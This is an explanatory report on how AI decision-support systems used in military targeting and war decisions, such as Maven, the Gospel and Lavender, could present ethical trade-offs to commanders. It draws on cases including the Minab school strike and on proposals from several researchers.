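# How AI decision support should present ethical considerations to national security leaders

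## The decision, the adviser and the choices in presenting ethics

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to inform or recommend a decision that a person formally makes. Armed forces now use such systems to sort intelligence, draft plans and propose targets. Those who receive the results include national security leaders, meaning anyone with authority over the use of force or comparable state action, from a senior commander to a head of government. Many of their decisions raise moral questions. A strike may kill noncombatants, and a more cautious plan may lead to the deaths of the leader's own soldiers. The software's designers must choose whether and how to present these considerations. Some people want the system to lay out the moral trade-offs. Others want it to rank the options on ethical criteria, or to report facts and leave the ethics to people.

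### Where the software enters

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decision support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that people built by hand. Machine learning replaced many of those rules with patterns learned from data, and large language models can now draft the briefing as well. The paper places these systems along the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. In the first two steps, the system turns raw intelligence into a picture of the situation. At the "decide" step, it can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, the alternative plans that a military staff puts before a commander.

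*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of AI decision-support systems: they take in data, generate insights for particular users, let users build their own displays, automate steps in carrying out a decision, share one body of knowledge, and connect to existing software. What users see depends on their jobs. An air defender might get a list of airborne threats and the units that could intercept them. A combatant commander, the officer who typically runs all US forces in one region of the world, might get a warning about unusual enemy behaviour, an assessment of the risk and suggestions for deterring it. By early 2026 every US combatant command held licences for one such system, Maven Smart System.

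The moral stakes are easiest to see in targeting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways work through an imagined case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask the system for targets and receive a ranked list. Each entry comes with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that a strike would cause. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. Then the target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft and weapons already in position. The weapon now available has a larger blast radius, so the system revises its collateral damage estimate. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

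Before those two people start weighing the options, the software has already selected and ranked the targets and generated strike options that, in this case, aim to minimise risk to civilians and to friendly forces. Those two aims can conflict, so an optimiser that pursues both needs some weighting between them. That weighting was set earlier, perhaps by an engineer, or perhaps without anyone deliberately choosing it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue more generally that the system has structured the decision before the human enters it.

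Far fewer people are involved in the decision to go to war. Political leaders make it, and senior commanders advise them on the options and likely results. AI can inform the decision through intelligence assessments, forecasts of how an adversary will react, or comparisons of military plans. The forecasts deserve particular caution. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which nobody has accurate models. Software can estimate the blast of a bomb fairly well, but more computing power does not remove the uncertainty about whether a government will back down after the bomb falls.

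### Ethical advice without AI

Leaders already have sources of ethical advice, which any AI system will either add to or replace. Lawyers are the most established of these sources. Article 82 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds the same duty in customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty. Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, notes that the United States accepts this article, although it objects to much else in the protocol.

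Legal advisers warn commanders against unlawful actions and outline alternatives, and they can do so without being asked. They do not replace the commander, though Dinstein names Israel as the exception because lawyers there can in practice veto a commander. Elsewhere, a commander who rejects legal advice and then commits a war crime can expect a court to treat the refusal as an aggravating circumstance. *JDP 3-46* (2018), the UK government's doctrine on legal support to operations, treats legal advice as essential to the strategic decision to commit forces as well as to the orders that follow.

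Chaplains are a less obvious source of ethical advice. Under the Department of the Navy's *Chaplain Advisement and Liaison* (2018), US Navy chaplains advise commanders on "morale, morals, ethics, and overall well-being" within the command, and on the religious and humanitarian aspects of its operations. They may not advise on identifying targets. Under the US Army's *Religious Support and Internal Advisement* (2017), chaplains also advise on how morals and ethics bear on command decisions, and the publication includes a framework for ethical reasoning during planning. The US Coast Guard's senior chaplain is the service chief's principal adviser on the moral implications of policy.

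Under joint US doctrine from 2013, chaplains could speak to the "ethical, moral, and religious dimensions" of targeting, but could not propose a target or advise on whether a particular building belonged on the target list or the no-strike list, according to extracts published by the Federation of American Scientists. This is a human precedent for an adviser who raises moral considerations without making a recommendation. The precedent is limited because chaplains hold back to keep their protected status as non-combatants under the laws of war, and software has no such status.

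Other moral judgments are already built into procedures when they reach the leader. Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and against whom forces may use force, and often whose approval they need. A collateral damage estimate expresses part of the expected harm to civilians as a figure that a commander can compare with a limit. Governments can change these rules and limits. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reported that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and widened the categories of targets, based on interviews with current and former national security personnel.

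The same article describes the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which the Pentagon launched in 2022. The programme called for deeper planning before an attack, including live mapping of where civilians were and detailed analysis of the risks to them. The administration ended it in 2025. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that top commanders had all advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep it. By the time that report came out in August 2026, the department was considering a partial restoration. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) found that the Pentagon had cut key civilian-protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

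Lawyers and chaplains have seen changes too. The US government has used roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and special assistant U.S. attorneys, who work as federal prosecutors, according to *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026). Hegseth ordered chaplains to concentrate on religious ministry (Sampson, 2025, *Hegseth orders overhaul of Chaplain Corps*). He later set up an Office of Religious Affairs that reports directly to him (Stassis, 2026, *Pentagon launches Office of Religious Affairs, will report directly to Hegseth*). It is unclear how either step affects the chaplains' role as ethics advisers. But a fair comparison is between AI advice and the human advice a commander would actually get, and in the United States the supply of that advice is changing.

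### Law and ethics

"Lawful" and "ethical" mean different things, though a designer might treat them as the same label because lawyers dominate this advice. Wiggins (2026), writing about chaplains in large-scale combat, takes ethics to mean what someone ought to do. The law of war mostly settles the narrower question of what someone may do without committing a violation.

Proportionality, the rule of war that expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage, shows the gap. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) gives a fuller wording, in which the harm covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and the advantage must be "concrete and direct". It finds that the rule binds all parties in both international and civil wars. Chatham House (2018) explains that a planner applying the rule has to work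 out whether the attack would cause the harm and whether the harm was to be expected. The planner must then compare the harm with the advantage, but the rule provides no common measure for weighing, for example, the destruction of a radar against harm to a family. *The principle of proportionality*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, ranks this among the hardest rules in the law of war to apply because the two things being compared are so different.

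An attack can pass this test and still kill civilians. The ICRC says such harm may be lawful, "albeit regrettable", if the attacker took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it and did not expect it to be excessive. When several plans meet both conditions, the law offers the commander little further guidance on which to choose. Ethical advice can add the most to that choice.

### One strike, three options

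Suppose a commander must disable an enemy air-defence post. The staff has prepared three courses of action, and the legal adviser has cleared all of them.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths | Expected deaths among own troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 12 | 0 |
| B | 75% | 3 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0 | 3 |

No option is best in every column, so the commander faces a moral trade-off, a choice in which doing better on one morally important factor means doing worse on another. The chance of success also matters morally, because a post that survives can shoot down aircrew the next day.

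A facts-only display would show only the figures in the table. A display of trade-offs would also show that moving from A to B spares nine civilians on average but loses one more soldier and lowers the chance of success by 15 percentage points, while moving from B to C spares three more civilians but loses two more soldiers and lowers the chance of success by another 35 points. A ranked list would order the options by a criterion such as expected deaths per successful strike, which puts B first, C second and A last.

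French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, argue for something close to the trade-off display, which they call an option generator. This AI adviser always offers several options with their pros and cons and never chooses between them.

The order of a ranked list depends largely on the criterion. If the options are ranked by chance of success, A comes first. If they are ranked by fewest expected deaths, counting every life equally, C comes first with 3, against 4 for B and 12 for A. Dividing those deaths by the chance of success gives the average toll if the commander repeated the same strike until it worked. By that measure, B comes first with 5.3, against 7.5 for C and 13.3 for A. A reasonable officer could defend any of these criteria.

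Even the plain table involves design choices that can affect the decision. It has a column for civilian deaths but none for injuries or ruined homes, though the proportionality rule covers all three. "Expected" means an average, so 12 expected deaths could mean that a dozen people live beside the post, or that there is a 30% chance that 40 people are sheltering in a basement nearby. Many commanders would see those as different decisions. The table also involves framing, which is the wording, order, grouping or visual form that a display gives to the same facts. Civilian deaths have to go in some column, and any position, first or last, frames the choice.

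### Too much trust and too little

How much these choices matter depends on how people treat the system's advice. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, and French and Lindsay describe two kinds of error it leads to. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert. For example, a commander might approve option A without learning that a clinic has opened next to the post, because the software didn't flag it and nobody checked. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. The commander might approve A because the software recommends it, even though live video shows buses full of families pulling up.

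People can also reject automated advice that is better than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. A commander who saw one bad collateral damage estimate last month might ignore a good one today and kill more people as a result. A warning against overtrust could make this worse, so telling users to be sceptical is not enough.

A slower danger is moral deskilling, the loss of skill in ethical judgment through lack of practice. French and Lindsay, who take the idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, argue that officers acquire and keep good judgment through habit, and that an officer who mostly watches a machine decide gets little practice.

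People can accept all of these definitions and still disagree about what belongs on the commander's screen. Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether software should assign relative weights to a soldier's life and a civilian's, and who would have the right to set them. Much of the rest is about facts. People disagree about whether a commander who sees option B at the top of a list would still look hard at A and C, whether the same commander would choose differently if the display counted survivors instead of deaths, and whether AI systems' moral assessments are good enough to show to someone about to order a strike. They also disagree about how far the commander should answer for a ranking that other people built if the strike goes wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these questions with students, cadets, operators and members of the public, and seldom with the ministers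 and generals who would make the choice.

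## What deployed systems show commanders now

Outsiders learn about these screens from official statements, vendor demonstrations, and anonymous sources who talk to journalists. Officials and vendors talk mostly about speed. Anonymous sources have their own motives, and readers can seldom check their claims. Governments classify much of the rest, so a feature missing from the public record may still exist.

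### From detection to strike order in Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System has the fullest public record of any system now in use. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir builds the current platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reconstructs how the system works from public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

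Computer-vision models first scan satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels. A user then selects a target, looks at which aircraft or other weapons are in the area, and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same interface and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

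Time, distance and fuel measure how quickly a strike can happen and how many resources it uses. CSIS gives them as examples, so the demonstrations may include other criteria, but its account doesn't list a forecast of civilian harm among them. CSIS does say that decision-makers need to see where civilian populations are, and that Maven brings this information into the same interface. That could mean a population layer on the map or a forecast for each weapon. A population layer shows a commander that there is a village near the target, while a forecast could show that the bomb on the aircraft at the top of the list is likely to kill four more villagers than the bomb on the second aircraft, which is ten minutes further away.

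CSIS also doesn't describe how Maven handles collateral damage estimates. US forces make these estimates, and they may make them inside Maven or import them from another program. Palantir's list of baseline capabilities, which it does not present as complete, covers battlespace management, target management, planning, computer vision, generative AI and "machine-assisted disclosure". The last of these helps officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies, and it includes a policy library that runs on a language model. There is no public documentation of a Maven tool for the rules on harming civilians. The imaginary target list that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe, with a collateral damage estimate in every entry, goes further than anything in CSIS's account of the real system.

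Maven ranks targets as well as weapons. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The formula behind either ranking is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether expected civilian deaths lower a target's place on the list or are left out of the ranking and considered only in a later check.

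That later check may well happen away from the screen. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the wider targeting process at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the combatant command for the Middle East, drawing on an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi. The commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander about the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff turn the plan into orders. The process considers civilians through the no-strike lists and the lawyer, so a commander could get a full account of the expected harm from the lawyer without seeing any of it in Maven.

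The Guardian reported early in the Iran war that Palantir's system also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If so, the software would be doing part of the lawyer's job, but the claim needs caution because CSIS does not describe such a feature and Defense One reports that a person does this task. The nearest official statement is about a different product, GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general platform for commercial AI models. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee that AI agents on that platform provide "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". Answering an officer's question about the law is a much smaller task than assessing a particular strike.

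### What the language model does

Maven's language model has been Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, although a contract dispute has put that arrangement in doubt. According to CSIS, language models let users question the system in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant about conditions on an imaginary battlefield, received information and proposed courses of action, and moved parts of the plan forward in the same window. The demonstration showed features that Palantir was then planning, so it is weak evidence of what officers see today.

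Accounts conflict on whether Claude proposed targets in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps coordinate Maven's other modules but does not recommend targets directly. The New York Times (2026) also reported that Claude "does not directly create targets", but said it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One's account looks better supported, because the parts of Maven that fuse data and assess damage are older than any large language model. The Decoder may have credited Claude with the whole system's output.

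Drafting courses of action may affect the moral content of a briefing more than finding targets does, because whoever drafts the options decides which plans the commander sees and which consequences the briefing mentions. None of these accounts covers what instructions, if any, the model had about civilian harm.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours of the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before the system existed. Stanley told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the same statement, he said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had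 fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures probably measure different things, but Stanley defines neither.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each target may have received more attention than that, since many people work in parallel and staffs prepare targets before a war. But the number of people can also shrink. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. CSIS also argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but these figures don't test that claim, because they measure output. Just Security, a law and policy forum, asks how much scrutiny anyone could realistically have applied at the pace of the first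 day.

Stanley's statement does not mention civilian harm. It was written for a hearing on technology and budgets, so the omission is weak evidence about the software, though it shows which qualities the department chose to advertise. Stanley describes Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" that serves everyone from the operator in the field to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President. If a president and a targeting cell look at the same layout, a default that suited the targeting cell, such as sorting by time to strike, could also appear on the president's screen.

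### Israel's Gospel and Lavender

Israel's systems are different in that people on both sides, the army and its critics, have described a civilian-harm figure on the screen, though they disagree about nearly everything else. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates how likely each person is to belong to an armed group.

*'The Gospel'* (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh, 2023), a Guardian report, cites intelligence sources who said each target had a file with a collateral damage score, the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. It also quotes a senior Israeli military source on a second display. Shortly before a strike, the source said, an algorithm estimates how many civilians remain and gives operators a green, yellow or red signal, "like a traffic signal". The source called the underlying measurement of civilians leaving a building "very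 accurate".

The score leaves more judgment to the commander than the signal does. A commander who sees a score of eight can consider whether the target is worth eight lives. A green light depends on a moral threshold that someone else has already set, which is the number of civilians who can remain. The public account does not give that number, and a commander who didn't know it either would be approving strikes without knowing what threshold had been applied.

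The score's accuracy depends on the civilian count used to calculate it. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said that software estimated the number of civilians in a suspect's home by taking the number of people who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house of ten people counted as five. Because families tend to leave together, the true number was more likely to be zero or ten, or fifteen if relatives had moved in. The display would show five in each case.

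The New York Times investigation *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (Kingsley, Odenheimer et al., 2024) also found that officers often relied on a crude statistical model based on mobile phone use across a wider area. It reported an order from the first day of the war that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Abraham's sources gave a similar limit of 15 or 20 for a junior militant. With a fixed limit, an officer can approve a strike by checking that the estimated civilian deaths are within it, without weighing those deaths against what the strike would achieve. An estimate that is wrong by a few people can then determine whether the strike is approved.

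The army rejects this account. In a statement the Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its procedures require assessing each target individually for military advantage and expected collateral damage, and that it uses several methods to estimate that damage.

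The sharpest dispute is about how long people spent on each review. Abraham's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a Lavender target, mainly to check that the person was male, even though a manual check of a sample had found the system wrong in about one case in ten. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the same error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. The army replied that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions, but it did not say how long this takes.

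These two accounts can both be accurate, since the army described what its directives require and the officers described what they say they did in the first weeks of the war. Only the officers' account includes a figure for the time involved, but it comes from six people whose names and records outsiders cannot examine, and it may not hold for other units or later months.

### The school in Minab

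On the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the attack killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, and wounded at least 95. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Just Security reports that the weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States was known to be using in the conflict.

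The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of CNN reporting, describes satellite images in which the school and the base shared one site in 2013. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 appeared to show people playing in the yard. Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, noted that the school also had its own website and was active on social media.

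At least one US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the note did not pass between the systems involved, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which retells a Bloomberg investigation from September, also reports that the information never reached the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

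The record did carry a warning about its age. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Xinhua's summary names two target databases, both of which showed that users had to update the information on Iranian targets before relying on it. Two of the sources quoted in Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

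Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, the sources said, and the analysts could not update every record in time. They started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened US forces. Many lower-priority sites kept their old entries, some a decade out of date. This order of work involved a moral trade-off. The analysts spent scarce hours protecting American troops, which left whoever now lived or studied beside an old military site exposed to the risk from stale records. The choice may have been defensible, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone put it to a commander in those terms. The alert flagged a record's age, and it applied to so many targets that it could not have singled out a school.

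A collateral damage estimate would probably not have helped if it drew on the same entry, because the software would have counted the people expected at a naval base. Every design this report compares, whether a table of trade-offs, an ethical ranking or a plain list of facts, would also have left out the children.

### Data, AI and human error

Anonymous officials disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Semafor noted that reviewers with outdated information and no comparison of new and old satellite images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. By September, according to Chennamkulath, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry had told Bloomberg that the inquiry found a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed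 timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These versions are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. Software can work as its makers intended and still turn an outdated record into a recommendation. People failed to correct the record, and other people overrode the warning. The old data and the bypassed alerts are the best-supported parts of the story, though many of the articles that repeat them rely on the same few CNN sources. How much AI contributed is less certain. Heavy reliance on the system would fit automation bias, but a commander who dismisses the system's warning is doing something different. Both may have happened, involving different people.

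The official position has been that humans always make the final decision on targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said so in March, as The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reported. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed this was true at Minab as well. Even if they are right, a person who approves a target after reading that it is a naval base has decided without knowing the most important fact about it.

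The Pentagon does not appear to have released the inquiry's report. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress. Cohen's sources said that commanders had never ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years. President Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

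A hearing in Washington on 16 September did little to settle the facts. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions shaped by AI. The host seems to have been the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, the congressional body that published *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and the Institute for Innovative Governance. None was a serving officer or came from Palantir, so the panel lacked the people best placed to describe what the screen shows. The commission added Abraham's Lavender investigation to its record.

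CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares new satellite images with old ones could plausibly have detected the fence, the separate entrance and the playground. But it would have produced another warning, and commanders in a hurry had already bypassed existing warnings.

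## The case for laying out trade-offs without ranking them

French and Lindsay argue for an option generator because of automation bias, which they think a warning does little to prevent. In one flight-simulator study they cite, participants often followed a computer aid even though the researchers had told them it could be wrong. A commander who gets a single plan can reject it only by trusting their own judgment over the machine's, with no alternative on the screen, so in practice the plan works as an order. Their first rule is therefore that a military AI adviser must never present only one course of action.

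Their other two reasons for the rule are that comparing plans guards against moral deskilling and keeps responsibility with a person. If a system proposed a single target and innocent people died, investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers or the technician on the ground, and perhaps nobody would be held responsible.

Within that rule, the software can report facts without suggesting what should follow from them, and remind troops of the rules of engagement. When there is time, it can also set out the pros and cons of each plan and challenge the assumptions behind each plan. French and Lindsay expect this to help most with the effects of combat stress, such as tunnel vision, overload, and the false belief that there are only two choices.

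The software may quote the law, but people must interpret it. French and Lindsay want a person to stay free to judge an act wrong even if the law permits it.

### One minute in Haditha

In November 2005, US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in Haditha, Iraq. French and Lindsay draw on a study by Mitt Regan of Georgetown Law and Kevin Mullaney of the US Naval Academy of a single minute of that day, which Regan described in a lecture at the University of Oxford (2019). A roadside bomb blew up a vehicle in a convoy and killed a Marine. About 30 seconds later, the convoy's leader, Sergeant Frank Wuterich, saw five young men standing beside a car. They were unarmed and made no move towards him. Less than a minute after the explosion, he knelt in the road and shot them. They were four college students and the driver they had hired to take them to class.

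The Marines missed that the car was riding too high to be full of explosives. French and Lindsay suggest that software could have scanned the scene and reported a civilian car without a heavy load. They think a calm reminder would have been even more useful, for example that civilians are probably present, that the rules prohibit firing unless fired upon, and that nobody is shooting.

The real rule, according to Regan, required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, and it allowed Marines to shoot anyone who showed hostile behaviour or hostile intent. A sensor can detect incoming fire, but deciding whether five men standing near a bomb site show hostile intent requires interpretation, which French and Lindsay leave to people. Under their design, the software could have presented the standard and reported that it had detected no weapons, but Wuterich would still have had to judge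 the men's intent, which was the hardest part.

The reminder also fits poorly with the ban on single options, since it in effect tells a soldier to hold fire. French and Lindsay would probably answer that a check on impulse is different from a push to attack. They contrast the reminder with the case of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew accepted a radar system's mistaken identification in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The distinction is reasonable, but soldiers who wait may die if the software misjudges a car that does hold a bomb.

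Regan offers two explanations of what went wrong. One is that reason failed to restrain Wuterich's fear and anger. The other is that he lacked the right emotion, a gut aversion to killing innocent people that might have made him look a little longer. Regan contrasts him with Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who was furious when he stepped in to stop US soldiers massacring Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. Regan calls the neuroscience behind the second explanation suggestive, not definitive. If that explanation is right, a neutral message might have given Wuterich the information he lacked without giving him a reason to care about it.

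### Milgram's rebellious peers

French and Lindsay support the idea of a questioning machine with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give what they believed were painful electric shocks to a stranger. They report that a rebellious peer or a second authority could lead volunteers to stop obeying the experimenter just by asking whether the group should be doing this.

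This is weaker support than it looks. Two peers in Milgram's experiment refused to go on, which is more than asking a question. Miller (2009) points out in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)* that obedience did not fall significantly when the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated the experiment decades later with one person refusing. Burger, quoted in Econlib (2017), adds that the volunteers could also see that refusing brought no bad consequences. The two procedures differed, so Burger's result doesn't overturn Milgram's. But an AI adviser looks more like Burger's single dissenter than Milgram's pair, and it can't physically leave the room. Direct tests of software that questions its users would be better evidence than either experiment.

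### An assistant for strategists

*An Ethically Assisted Future*, a Naval War College paper by US Navy commander Aaron Robinson, proposes a similar adviser for people who plan wars, called an Ethical Assistant. The strategist first states the country's values and the harm it would accept, which could include civilian deaths in strikes or famine in a third country. The assistant then models how adversaries, allies and neutral states might respond. It produces a range of outcomes and flags the points where the plan is most likely to violate the stated values.

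The assistant would keep comparing events with what leaders said at the start of the war. Robinson expects their values to shift as they fight, because success tempts them to aim for more and heavy losses make them want revenge. This comparison could be the assistant's most useful feature, because a cabinet in the third year of a war may not remember what it once considered unacceptable. A more advanced assistant might also recommend changes to the plan instead of only generating options, but a person would still choose.

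The test case is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Robinson thinks an assistant would have noticed that the United States did not intervene when Iraq used chemical weapons in the 1980s. It would have concluded that Washington's main concerns were Al Qaeda getting Iraqi weapons and the stability of a Western-led economic order, including its oil supply. This would not necessarily have weakened the case for war, but it would have made the debate more honest. The assistant would have warned against barring every member of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from government, because the ban treated them all as guilty and left people desperate to support their families. It would also have pointed out that successful raids were helping the insurgents recruit.

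All of this benefits from hindsight, as Robinson partly concedes. Prominent people gave similar warnings at the time, which others dismissed as party politics. Robinson believes leaders would have taken the warnings more seriously from a machine because it has no agenda of its own. That seems optimistic, since opponents of its conclusions could have attacked the agency that built it. The intelligence on Iraq's weapons was also wrong, and an assistant working from the same reports would have started from the same error.

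### Three routes to the hospital

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this idea with a fictional scenario in which a soldier lies unconscious after an attack and needs surgery at once. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander turns to a driverless ground vehicle, which presents three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy is most likely to spot the vehicle and may also direct more fire at the rest of the unit. The second runs under trees, but debris could block it. The third is the best hidden, but it is slow and steep and could drain the vehicle's power.

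The commander sees the journey time, the chance of detection, the energy needed, the risk of a breakdown and an estimate of the mission's complexity. The commander tests how changes in speed affect the risk of detection, then picks the second route. The vehicle must report back if its exposure rises above a set level, or if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey.

This is close to what French and Lindsay want, because it offers several real options and a person chooses between them. But the indicators that Hepworth and colleagues name, though detailed, leave out the most important number, which is the patient's chance of surviving on each route. The commander has to infer it from the journey time, even though the vehicle already receives the patient's vital signs live.

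Later in the story, a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7% to the drive, and the vehicle's request for guidance doesn't get through. It takes the detour, and the commander approves it afterwards. An option generator needs someone to receive the options, so when the link fails, the software has to choose. The moral judgment then rests on the limits the commander set in advance. On a 40-minute drive, an extra 7% is less than three minutes, which could be trivial for a stable patient and fatal for one who is bleeding. A limit based on the patient's condition would have been a better instruction.

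### An adviser that asks questions

The ethicists Lara and Deckers propose software that gives no answers to moral questions. It is meant for ordinary decisions, not military ones. The user gives a judgment first, and the software responds with Socratic questions. It checks the facts, asks what key words mean, looks for contradictions, and compares the judgment with the main positions in ethics and with common opinion. It can also warn users who are tired, hungry or too hot to think well. Once they have decided, it advises them on how to carry out the decision. Lara later expanded the design into a conversational program called SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*.

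Suppose the commander in the air-defence example chooses B because it is "balanced". A Socratic adviser might ask what "balanced" means, and whether B would still seem balanced if the expected civilian deaths were in the commander's home town. It might also point out that B fails one time in four and that the commander has been awake for 30 hours.

Lara and Deckers compare this with systems in which users rank their own values and the software works out what to do. They object that users can accept the result without understanding how it follows from their values, and that they have little reason to question those values. Both objections would apply to a commander who sets the weights for a ranked list once and then follows it for a year.

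The Socratic design also has an advantage over the option generator, because the commander speaks before the machine's list can anchor the choice. A designer could combine the two by showing the facts, asking for a provisional choice with a reason, and only then giving the strongest objection to that choice.

The two proposals differ sharply over people's trust in machines. Lara and Deckers expect a machine's questions to persuade people more than another person's would, because people trust computers to be free of some human failings, and they count this as a benefit. French and Lindsay see the same trust as the main danger, and a leading question from a trusted machine could steer a commander as firmly as a recommendation.

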